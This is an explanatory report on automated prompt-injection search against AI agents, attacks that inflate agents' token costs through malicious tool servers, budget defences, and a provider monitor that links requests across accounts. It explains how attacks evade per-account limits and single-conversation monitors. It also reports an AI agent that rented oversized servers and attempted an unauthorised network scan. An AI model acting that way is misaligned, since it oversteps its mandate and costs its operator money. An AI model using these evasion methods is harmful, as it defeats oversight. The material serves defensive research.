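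The tools differ mainly in how they revise their attacks. Blind repetition resends the same text, or random variants of it, and needs feedback only to know when to stop. In a tree search, a language model acting as the attacker writes several injections, then rewrites the most promising ones based on how the agent responded. This requires a score that separates near misses from complete failures. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model after each batch of attempts, making it more likely to produce text like the injections that worked. In principle, the only feedback this method needs is whether each attempt succeeded, but it needs many attempts, and some of them have to succeed.

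### Two jailbreaking tools on AgentDojo

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two tools built to get forbidden answers out of chatbots. One is a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In this version, it started from three injections, wrote three rewrites of each, kept at most the eight that a judge model scored highest, and went up to five levels deep.

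The other was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which needs the target model's internal weights. It surrounds the malicious request with 30 tokens (fragments of text) that look like gibberish. It uses the weights to calculate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to reply that it will carry out the request. It tests 256 candidates, keeps the best and repeats the process 800 times.

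The test covered 80 task pairs, each made up of a user's legitimate task and an attacker's malicious one. Each tool searched four times per pair from different starting points, and Hofer and colleagues ran each resulting injection six times.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP's injections succeeded in 44.6% of runs and GCG's in 23.0%. On GPT-5, TAP's succeeded in 4.5%. GCG needs a model's weights to search, and OpenAI keeps GPT-5's private, so GCG could only be tested there with strings it had found on open models. Those worked less than 1% of the time. Even when GCG had the weights, they seem to have helped it little. In two of the four environments, a version that chose replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the version that used the weights.

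The two models were also vulnerable to different attacks. Text that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked on Qwen on the first attempt, but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal document content and presented the malicious step as part of the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask a question before acting, which stopped many attacks because the attacker had no way to answer.

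When TAP's judge reported a success on GPT-5, the agent had carried out the malicious task only 29% of the time, so the search could stop too early or pursue the wrong rewrites. Attacker models sometimes refused to help, and a few wrote injections that told the target the injection was malicious.

Hofer and colleagues also used both tools to search for a general attack, text that an attacker can wrap around any malicious request. They developed it on 18 task pairs at once. TAP's general attack had an average success rate of 45.2% on Qwen and 4.7% on GPT-5, about the same as its tailored attacks. But over repeated tries on GPT-5, the general attack succeeded on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored attacks.

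The study describes these as results within four attempts. But if single runs succeed 4.7% of the time on average, four runs per pair can break at most 18.8% of the pairs. So the 30% must also count the repeated runs of each injection, up to 24 per pair. On that reading, the general attack's 90 or so successes covered 24 of the 80 pairs, while a similar number of successes by the tailored injections covered only about 11. An attacker with one particular goal and enough tries would have been about twice as likely to succeed with the general attack as with the tailored injections.

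A general attack also suits planted text, because the attacker needn't know what the user will ask. But Hofer and colleagues' attack never worked on GPT-5 in the travel environment, which they had left out of the search. It also needed a capable attacker model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections instead of GPT-5, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

### Learning when every attempt fails

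Reinforcement learning struggles with a target that almost never gives in. The usual method for training these attackers draws a group of injections, gives each a reward R, and calculates its advantage over the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes injections with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and one of eight injections succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail in 92% of groups.

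*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, a tool that avoids this problem with a second signal. Another language model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. Eight failures then receive eight different rewards, and training can continue. The comparison's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the search uses up its budget, so actual successes matter more later.

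AutoInject uses a small attacker model with 1.5 billion parameters and makes at most 260 queries for each task pair. Across all 949 task pairs in AgentDojo, it succeeded on 58% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and 11.5% with GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten templates succeeded on 23.6% and 1.6%, respectively. The comparison favors AutoInject because it can try hundreds of texts, while a template is one fixed text.

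Chen and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from volume alone. On the banking tasks, they switched off both the training and the comparison signal, so the attacker model just kept writing injections until one worked. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, this was nearly as effective as the full method, with a success rate of 90.5% compared with 97.7%. Against the stronger GPT-5-nano, the full method roughly doubled the success rate, from 17.4% to 36.6%.

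Chen and colleagues then attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. AutoInject succeeded on 21.88% of task pairs, while five of the six templates never worked and the sixth worked once. The percentage comes from seven successes on 32 of the hardest task pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 39%. The result shows that the training left gaps that a fixed set of attacks did not reveal, but the sample is too small to show how large they are.

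In the main tests, AutoInject also received feedback on whether the agent had completed the user's own task, which a real attacker rarely knows. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could find strings on one model and reuse them on others. One nonsensical string worked on 70 of the 949 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only two with GPT-5-nano.

### What a search costs

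Tree search and AutoInject start again for every task. Two other tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use reinforcement learning to train one attacker on many tasks, and that attacker can then write an injection for a new task straight away. The training takes far more attempts. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both tools against Qwen3-4B with their standard settings, using about 32,000 attempts for RL-Hammer and 16,000 for PISmith. RL-Hammer found one working injection for every 7.5 attempts and PISmith one for every 2.2. A tree search can take 250 attempts on a single task and stops at its first success, so it is a poor way to collect thousands of working injections.

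Software can search for attacks on agents at little cost. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a reinforcement-learning attacker can cost more than $100 for 10,000 queries to a target such as GPT-5. Instead of training a model, the paper's own tool, PIMiner, keeps written notes on which strategies worked, for which kinds of task and on which models. For each new target, it chooses up to three relevant strategies and makes at most ten attempts, revising the attack after each failure. Compiling the notes cost about $20 in queries to the target models, not including the subscription for the Claude model that wrote the attacks.

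With ten attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo tasks, PIMiner succeeded on 53.3% of tasks against GPT-5.1, 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% (one task) against Claude Opus 4.5. It had practised on Sonnet 4.5 but not on the other two models.

Someone hoping to redirect thousands of refunds can easily spend $100 on a search. Failed attempts may be a bigger obstacle because somebody could notice them, but practice makes them less frequent. *PISmith* (2026) reports that more varied training raised the attacker's success on the first attempt from 87% to 99% against a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign. Its success within ten attempts was 100% either way, but the extra training removed most of the failures that a defender might have seen.

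### Searching over sequences of tool calls

Some harmful goals require several tool calls in the right order. An agent might have to find a list of contacts, write a malicious file and then send it to everyone on the list. An attack can get past the model's refusals and still fail because the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments or skips a step.

*T-MAP* (2026) learns from the agent's whole sequence of tool calls. The attacker is the agent's own user and asks for something harmful directly, rather than hiding an injection in a document. T-MAP stores the best prompt it has found for each of the 64 combinations of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of request. After every attempt, a language model reviews the agent's tool calls and records each step from one tool to the next, along with whether it worked and why. T-MAP uses this record to write new prompts that steer the agent towards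 steps that have worked before and away from those that have failed.

The main test used an agent running on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including Gmail, Slack and a code runner, with 300 prompts in each. T-MAP ended with a prompt that led to the complete harmful action in 57.8% of the cells. Repeatedly writing new prompts without learning from the results achieved 10.0%, and a search that reused successful prompts but ignored the tool calls achieved 32.5%. Because T-MAP could try each cell several times, these percentages are a poor guide to the chance that a single prompt works.

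Without the record of tool steps, T-MAP's result dropped by about 13 percentage points, and the share of cells whose best prompt ended in a tool error rose from 11% to 20%, so the record helped mostly with the mechanics of using the tools. T-MAP also found more ways to do harm, averaging 22 different successful sequences per environment, compared with six for fresh prompts. Blocking one suspicious sequence may therefore leave many others open. However, the environments lacked the permission checks and confirmation steps that real deployments often have, which would have stopped some of the attacks.

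### More attacks without more variety

Developers can train a model to ignore the attacks that such software finds. He et al. used the injections from RL-Hammer and PISmith to test whether training on a larger collection of attacks produces a stronger defence.

Both tools searched for injections on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks do not overlap with AgentDojo's. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and succeeded on 69% of the task pairs, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33%. He and colleagues also ran both tools against Llama 3.1 8B, then trained each model on each collection of injections in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

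They then attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo task pairs with three methods not used in training: a fixed set of injections, TAP, and a genetic search, which keeps a varied population of injections and mutates them. The table gives the number of task pairs broken by whichever method did best, including results for a third collection from PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
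|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but three of the four differences between the collections amount to only one or two task pairs and could easily be chance. For Llama, the collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. Only one row, Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, is therefore evidence that a much larger collection can do worse. In the other Qwen row, the larger collection did slightly better. The safer conclusion is that 2,850 additional attacks brought no clear benefit.

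He and colleagues attribute this to the attackers repeating themselves. When an attacker is rewarded for every success, training gives it no incentive to find a second technique once one works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they do so by rewarding differences in wording, which the attacker can produce by rephrasing the same trick. A model trained on thousands of these rephrasings may learn to resist only that trick.

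OpenAI had already noted this problem when it announced *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), saying that automated red-teamers "often repeat known attack strategies". *AutoPI* (2026) similarly observes that most tools for finding injections aim for success and few queries, without deliberately seeking variety.

He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, so that they could measure techniques instead of wording. From these descriptions they identified 32 basic techniques. Another model graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully the techniques found so far could explain an unfamiliar attack. As RL-Hammer collected more injections against Qwen3-4B, its score on a set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20.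 PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds. Both tools kept finding working injections, but few of the new ones added a technique that the unseen attacks used.

PIPETTE includes this grade, E, in the attacker's reward. A successful injection earns an extra reward proportional to 1 − E, so an injection that the known techniques fully explain earns nothing extra. The software updates the list of techniques every 25 training steps, which prevents the attacker from continually earning the extra reward for the same new technique. PIPETTE's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60, and training on its collection gave the strongest defence in all four setups.

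That collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so size is not harmful in itself and may have contributed to the result. He and colleagues do not claim to have proved that repetition alone weakened the defences, and they have not checked the grading model against human judgements.

### What remained after 250 rewrites

He and colleagues combined PIPETTE's attacks with a more elaborate training method, in which the agent reasons about whether the material it reads contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. They tested three models trained this way on the same 40 task pairs, allowing about 250 rewrites for each.

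| Model | Genetic search, before training | Genetic search, after | TAP, before | TAP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |

At the highest remaining rate, 10%, the search still broke four of the 40 task pairs. He and colleagues had chosen these pairs because simple attacks already worked on them with an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rate over all tasks may be lower. However, a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, without any information about how the defence worked. Since a stronger attacker model made such a difference in Hofer and colleagues' study, 10% may underestimate what a capable attacker could achieve.

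Attacks can also succeed less often because the agent has become less able to complete tasks of any kind. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%. After training with PIPETTE's full method, Llama still completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 93%, down from 94%.

### Who gains from automated search

Automation lowers the skill and labour an attack requires, which seems to favour attackers, though defenders can run the same software before release. Developers have much better conditions than attackers do, because they see every tool call, know exactly where the injection is and can make 30,000 failed attempts without losing an account.

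Large developers also have far more computing power. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals did. In July 2026, the company's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an attacker model that trained against a range of defending models while they learned to resist it. According to OpenAI, this took as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the new model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

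Yet 27.0% of the human-devised attacks on Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. The results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks contain different attacks, but they are consistent with the concern about variety. An attacker can keep using a single technique for as long as it works, so a developer has to prepare even for techniques that its own software may never have found. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that its attacker has had less practice with attacks spread over several messages or hidden in images.

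As in the public competition, attacks found on weaker open models often fail on frontier ones. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is also unclear whether defences tested on smaller models would work on frontier ones, since He and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters.

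Practice on one model can still help an attacker against another, because a technique may carry over even when the exact wording does not. Hofer and colleagues tested only whether GCG's gibberish transfers between models, not whether TAP's readable text does. PIMiner's notes, which describe strategies in plain language, helped it attack models it had never practised on, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

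An attacker can avoid the problem by practising on the target's own model, though the provider of a commercial model could notice one customer sending many variants of the same injection. If the model can be downloaded, the attacker can run the search where nobody else can see it. Automated search also breaks small open models most easily, so the deployers most at risk from it are those who run such a model and give it powerful tools.

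## Requests that make an agent run up tool calls and costs

An attacker can run up an operator's bill by making an agent do far more ordinary work than the job requires. Unlike software that searches for injections, this attacker doesn't need the agent to do something it should have refused. Invicti reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place on OWASP's 2026 list after OWASP redefined it to focus on attackers triggering expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves.

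### Why long runs cost so much

Each time the agent loop repeats, the software normally sends the model the whole history again, and the provider charges for all of it. Suppose the first call contains P tokens, each later call adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls in total. The total input, in the formula that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use, is

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2.

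The second term grows roughly with the square of N. In an invented example, the shop's refund agent starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 2,000 with each tool call and its result, at a price of £2 per million input tokens. Many providers also cache, or store, text they have already processed and charge less when the agent sends it again. The last column assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and never expires. The figures exclude output tokens.

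| Model calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120,000 | £0.24 | £0.06 |
| 20 | 440,000 | £0.88 | £0.16 |
| 40 | 1,680,000 | £3.36 | £0.48 |
| 80 | 6,560,000 | £13.12 | £1.60 |

Without caching, doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the cost. Caching cuts the cost of 80 calls by 88% because repeated text is billed at a lower rate, but the amount of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of calls.

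Dropping old results would stop the growth, but the agent may need what it read earlier. If each call contained only the starting prompt and the latest result, 80 calls would cost £0.80 even without caching. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. The agents completed only two when the software deleted those results. When it replaced them with short summaries, the agents completed 10 or 11, depending on the provider.

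A small test in the same study shows the repeated charge directly. The testers added 400 tokens of padding to every result from a document search and changed nothing else. The next three model calls contained 404, 812 and 1,214 more tokens than in an ordinary run.

Errors lengthen a run too, because the agent usually reads the error message and tries again. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accidental case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's accounting agent came across a corrupted record, and the tool for formatting it failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

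### A tool server that stretches the job

In January 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues showed in *Beyond Max Tokens* how an attacker could deliberately cause such a run. Their attacker controls a tool server, the outside program that carries out an agent's tool calls. The agent connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The attacker can't alter the model, the user's request or the agent's instructions, and has to wait for the agent to call the tool.

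The malicious server keeps the tool's name and eventually returns the correct result, but first it divides the job into numbered rounds and requires the agent to write out a long filler sequence in each one. If the agent shortens the sequence, the server sends a correction and restarts the round. Automated search, similar to the tree searches used to find injections, refined the wording of the server's descriptions and messages.

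Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen-3-32B, on 464 simple requests that each needed one tool. Depending on the model, the attack raised average output per request from between 87 and 1,298 tokens to between about 57,000 and 90,000.

The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large. Zhou and colleagues call this an increase in cost, but they counted only output tokens, and a bill would also include input tokens. The multiple also depends heavily on how much output a model normally produces. Seed-32B produced more than Mistral Large under attack, but its smallest increase was only 66-fold because its ordinary answers were much longer.

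Energy use rose by about 100 to 560 times. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the graphics memory reserved for ongoing conversations, compared with typically less than 1% in normal use. Other work on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed. A company that runs its own model may not get a larger bill from a provider, but its honest customers would have to wait.

The agents usually still completed their tasks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76% to 96% of runs both followed the costly procedure and ended with a correct result, compared with 84% to 100% correct without the attack. Checking final answers would therefore do little to reveal the attack. Two safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, which is unsurprising because a long list of filler contains nothing harmful.

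All of this took place in a simulator whose tools returned placeholder data. A real attacker would first have to get a company to connect its agent to the malicious server, or take over a server the company already uses.

### How to read the largest multiples

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who has taken over the results of an approved tool. They report an even larger ratio, 14,293, but it divides all the input in a session by the input of its first call. Any session with several calls therefore scores above one, and a very short first prompt can make the ratio enormous.

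Among the 69 attack sessions with known prices, the most expensive cost $3.40 and 51 cost more than $0.10. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025.

When the study limited both attack and ordinary sessions to four turns, steady padding raised the cost by only 25% to 31%. A variant that kept its early results small and padded only later ones cost about the same as an ordinary session, or less. Most of the added cost therefore comes from making the agent take more turns, as the formula would suggest.

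### A budget that retries cannot renew

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, a paper from November, tested a defence against three attacks:

- **Growing context:** up to four times per task, the attacker adds 128 KiB of repetitive text (about 131,000 characters) that stays in the history.
- **Oversized output:** one tool result contains up to 512 KiB of extra text.
- **False timeouts:** up to four tool calls never reach the tool, and the agent receives an error message that tells it to try again.

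The defence gives control of the budget to ordinary software that the operator trusts, instead of the agent. This software divides each kind of task into subtasks beforehand, such as finding the order, checking the claim and making the payment for a refund. It counts a subtask as finished only when the business's own records confirm it, whatever the agent reports. It then passes on a short summary instead of the full history, which limits the growth in input.

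Each subtask gets one token budget, based on how many tokens ordinary runs have needed. Retrying, restarting or replanning doesn't renew it. Before every model call, a gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use, and blocks the call if the remaining budget is too small.

If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the software can rebuild a clean context and try again. Each task gets up to three of these attempts, which draw on a reserve of 10% of the total budget that never refills.

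Chen and colleagues compared an agent with this defence to a similar agent without it on 127 test tasks, mostly from telecom, retail, airlines and banking. The table gives average tokens per task for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Task success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | Same (76%) |
| Growing context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
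| Oversized output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence worked best against oversized output. It saved tokens against growing context, but the agent completed fewer tasks, with a success rate of 43% compared with 57% without the defence. False timeouts hardly affected costs. They mainly reduced task success, which fell from 76% to 43% for the unprotected agent. The defence raised it only to 48%.

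The protection did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the second model tested, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Results varied between settings. With Qwen, success on retail tasks fell by five percentage points, but that is only two tasks out of 39.

The design works only if the operator can list the subtasks in advance and check each one against reliable records. A refund desk can do both, but an agent doing open-ended research often has no record showing when a step is complete.

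### What the ordinary limits count

Most deployers will use simpler controls, and each of them counts only part of the cost.

| Limit | What it counts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per account | Messages from a user | One message that starts a long run, or text planted in a tool result |
| Steps or tool calls per run | The agent's actions | A few calls with huge results or long outputs |
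| Retries | Repeated failures | A tool that reports progress instead of an error |
| Size of each tool result | Text in one result | Many results just under the limit |
| Tokens per run | Text the model reads and writes | Many runs within the limit, and fees for paid tools |
| Total spending per day | Money across all runs | Little, if the total is up to date, but honest users lose service as well |

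When Zhou and colleagues capped tokens and tool calls, the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. Like a cap on refund size, these caps limit the loss from each run but not the number of runs.

Limits work better in combination. Zhang and colleagues limited total input, input growth between calls, the number of tool calls, and spending. At the middle setting, the growth limit stopped a run if its input jumped by more than 10,000 tokens or by more than three times the size of the first prompt, but it ignored jumps of 2,000 tokens or fewer. It wrongly stopped only two of 1,050 harmless runs.

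In the team's tests, the four limits together stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Those recordings could not adapt to the defence, so the team also built attacks designed to avoid the growth limit. The other limits stopped these before they had spent more than about $0.10.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in the full code of 95 public projects for MCP tool servers and connections. Seventeen projects had one, and only one project limited cost. But this is weak evidence of how many deployers are protected. The maintainers of one official MCP software kit replied that the application that runs the agent is responsible for controlling what returns to the model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude the same.

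### How a budget can shut out real users

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent £200 a day and switches it off when the money runs out. An attacker finds a complaint that triggers 40 model calls, which cost £3.36 without caching. Sixty such complaints exhaust the budget, and a single account with a quota of 20 requests an hour can send them in three hours. The shop has limited its loss to about £200, but honest customers can't get a refund from the agent until the next day. With caching, the attacker would need about 417 complaints to exhaust the budget, which would take most of a day or require more accounts.

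Limits on a single run can have the same effect on a smaller scale. When Chen and colleagues switched off their defence's recovery reserve, task success across all levels of attack fell from 58% to 21% under growing context, from 64% to 23% under oversized output, and from 55% to 31% under false timeouts. If the defence has no way to recover from its own interruptions, an attacker could thus use them to make most tasks fail.

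Tight limits on tool calls or spending interrupt legitimate work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool calls stopped all 60 ordinary workflows of eight to twelve steps. A fixed budget of $0.10 stopped nine of 24 longer workflows, each after nine of its ten milestones, so the operator paid for most of the work without getting a finished result. Another budget released up to $0.16 as the agent made verified progress, and 22 of the 24 workflows finished. Because this budget also allowed more spending, the comparison doesn't show whether checking progress helped.

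Microsoft recommends stopping an agent run to control costs only as a last resort, because halting a legitimate run "causes the outage you were trying to ...". Its software first tries to make the next call cheaper, for example by switching to a less expensive model, shortening the prompt or fixing a loop. If it halts a run, it rejects all further calls on that run until an operator resumes it.

The shop could also give each customer a separate allowance and reserve part of the daily budget for people whose orders it has verified. An attacker would then need many accounts to exhaust the rest.

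A spending limit also needs current figures. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports warnings that cloud billing runs about a day behind agents' spending. In the accounting case, a limit based on such figures would have taken effect long after the agent had spent the $50,000. A deployer can avoid the delay by counting tokens and tool fees as each call happens.

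### Evidence outside the laboratory

Good public evidence that criminals use these attacks is lacking. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how common they are or explain why someone would carry them out. The evidence may be lacking partly because wasting an operator's budget brings the attacker no money, unless a competitor or an extortionist is behind it. Deployers may also mistake an attack for a fault, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

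The closest documented case involved people defending their own network. In May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure, in order to scan the network. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Causes $6,531 AWS Bill by Attempting Unauthorized Network Scan*, members responded by feeding the agent false information to waste its resources. The post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* also describes efforts to waste the agent's paid network traffic and to trap it with "tarpits", which keep automated visitors busy with worthless text.

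The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon's cloud service. It is unclear how much of that the members caused, because the agent had rented five oversized servers on its own. But the case shows that outsiders can try to waste an operator's money through an agent without access to the operator's account.

Attackers can also run up large bills by stealing access to a model. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers obtained its access keys and used them to run Claude through Amazon's cloud. The attackers sent requests straight to the model and did not need to deceive an agent, so limits inside the agency's own agents would not have counted those requests. The agency would have needed a spending limit on the cloud account, and keys that expire or that it could quickly cancel.

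## A provider's monitor that compares many accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can stay below any quota or spending limit on each of them. The attacker can also evade a monitor that reads one conversation at a time by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and sending them from different accounts.

In May 2026, a team that included the computer scientist Davis Brown tested a monitor that a model provider could use to compare conversations across accounts. The experiment dealt with people who misuse a provider's agents to carry out cyberattacks, so only some of the results apply when an outsider attacks a shop's refund agent.

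### Why limits on each account fail

Some of the best figures on attackers with many accounts come from distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest unauthorised campaign the company has measured to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 860 a day for each account, or one every 100 seconds, a rate that a programmer with a busy coding agent could also reach. In another case, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Few paying customers would accept a quota low enough to block that traffic.

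Banning accounts one at a time doesn't help much. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba operators moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Some attackers don't need their own accounts. Anthropic found one who rotated stolen access keys so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

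Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. In the distillation cases, shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing helped connect the accounts. The wording of requests can also connect them. Anthropic points out that a prompt asking for expert data analysis looks ordinary by itself, but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

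The parts of a divided task resemble each other less. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations by giving Claude agents technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic spent ten days finding and banning the accounts.

### From one conversation to one user

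If all the parts of an attack are in one conversation, a monitor can catch it by reading the whole conversation, as *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each part.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that tracks each user across conversations. It kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and a second model read them together. Keeping only the latest requests worked poorly because enough harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of memory.

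The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the stored requests raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker could still increase the number of false alarms by mixing in enough harmless requests.

The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. The May 2026 experiment dropped this assumption and grouped requests by topic, regardless of who sent them.

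### An attack divided among agents

To test such a monitor, the team first built an attack for it to catch. A coordinating model received a hard cybersecurity exercise, divided it into small jobs and gave them to separate agents running on GPT-5.2. One agent might explain a script while another summarised a recording of network traffic. Only the coordinator had information about what the answers were for. An ordinary monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent-based attacks.

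Coordinating GPT-5.2 agents gave a weak model much of a strong model's ability. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten exercises alone but 37% to 40% as a coordinator. The stronger GLM-5 solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% as a coordinator. An attacker who already has a model as capable as GLM-5 gains little from a monitored provider and may never use one.

### How suspicion builds up

The monitor processes each security-related request in five steps:

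1. A first model scores how suspicious the request looks in its own conversation, as an ordinary monitor would.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
3. The software compares the list with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier requests, and adds the request to the clusters it matches. These may contain requests from many accounts.
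4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a second language model reads a summary of the cluster and the stored conversations, and decides whether to allow the request.

The second model gives much more weight to similar evidence from several sessions than to evidence repeated within one session. The team instructed it not to refuse requests just because they mention vulnerabilities or security competitions.

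Weak signals become useful when a provider combines many of them. In an invented example, the first model rates 5% of harmless requests on some subject as mildly suspicious, and 30% of the fragments of an attack. No provider could refuse every request rated mildly suspicious. But if the scores are independent, the chance that five or more requests in a cluster of 20 look suspicious is about 0.3% when the requests are harmless and 76% when they are attack fragments.

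The calculation also shows a weakness, because the chance falls to about 1% if the cluster contains two attack fragments and 18 harmless requests on the same subject. The real monitor reduces this problem by keeping only the most suspicious conversations. But with enough honest traffic, some of the conversations it keeps will be harmless ones that happened to look suspicious.

### Why most requests are hardly delayed

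About 99% of traffic is only given a first score and sorted into clusters, which adds negligible delay. The rest also waits for a second language model to read several conversations, which takes longer.

Sorting is fast because the software never rebuilds the clusters from scratch. With 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 short arithmetic comparisons, while comparing every pair of clusters would take 499,500. In the team's measurements, the computation needed for sorting grew in proportion to the number of clusters, as did the memory the monitor needed.

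### How many campaigns it caught

The team mixed the attacks with simulated harmless traffic in two proportions. The table compares the new monitor with an ordinary one that scored each conversation separately. Recall is the share of campaigns caught, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations flagged.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
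|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

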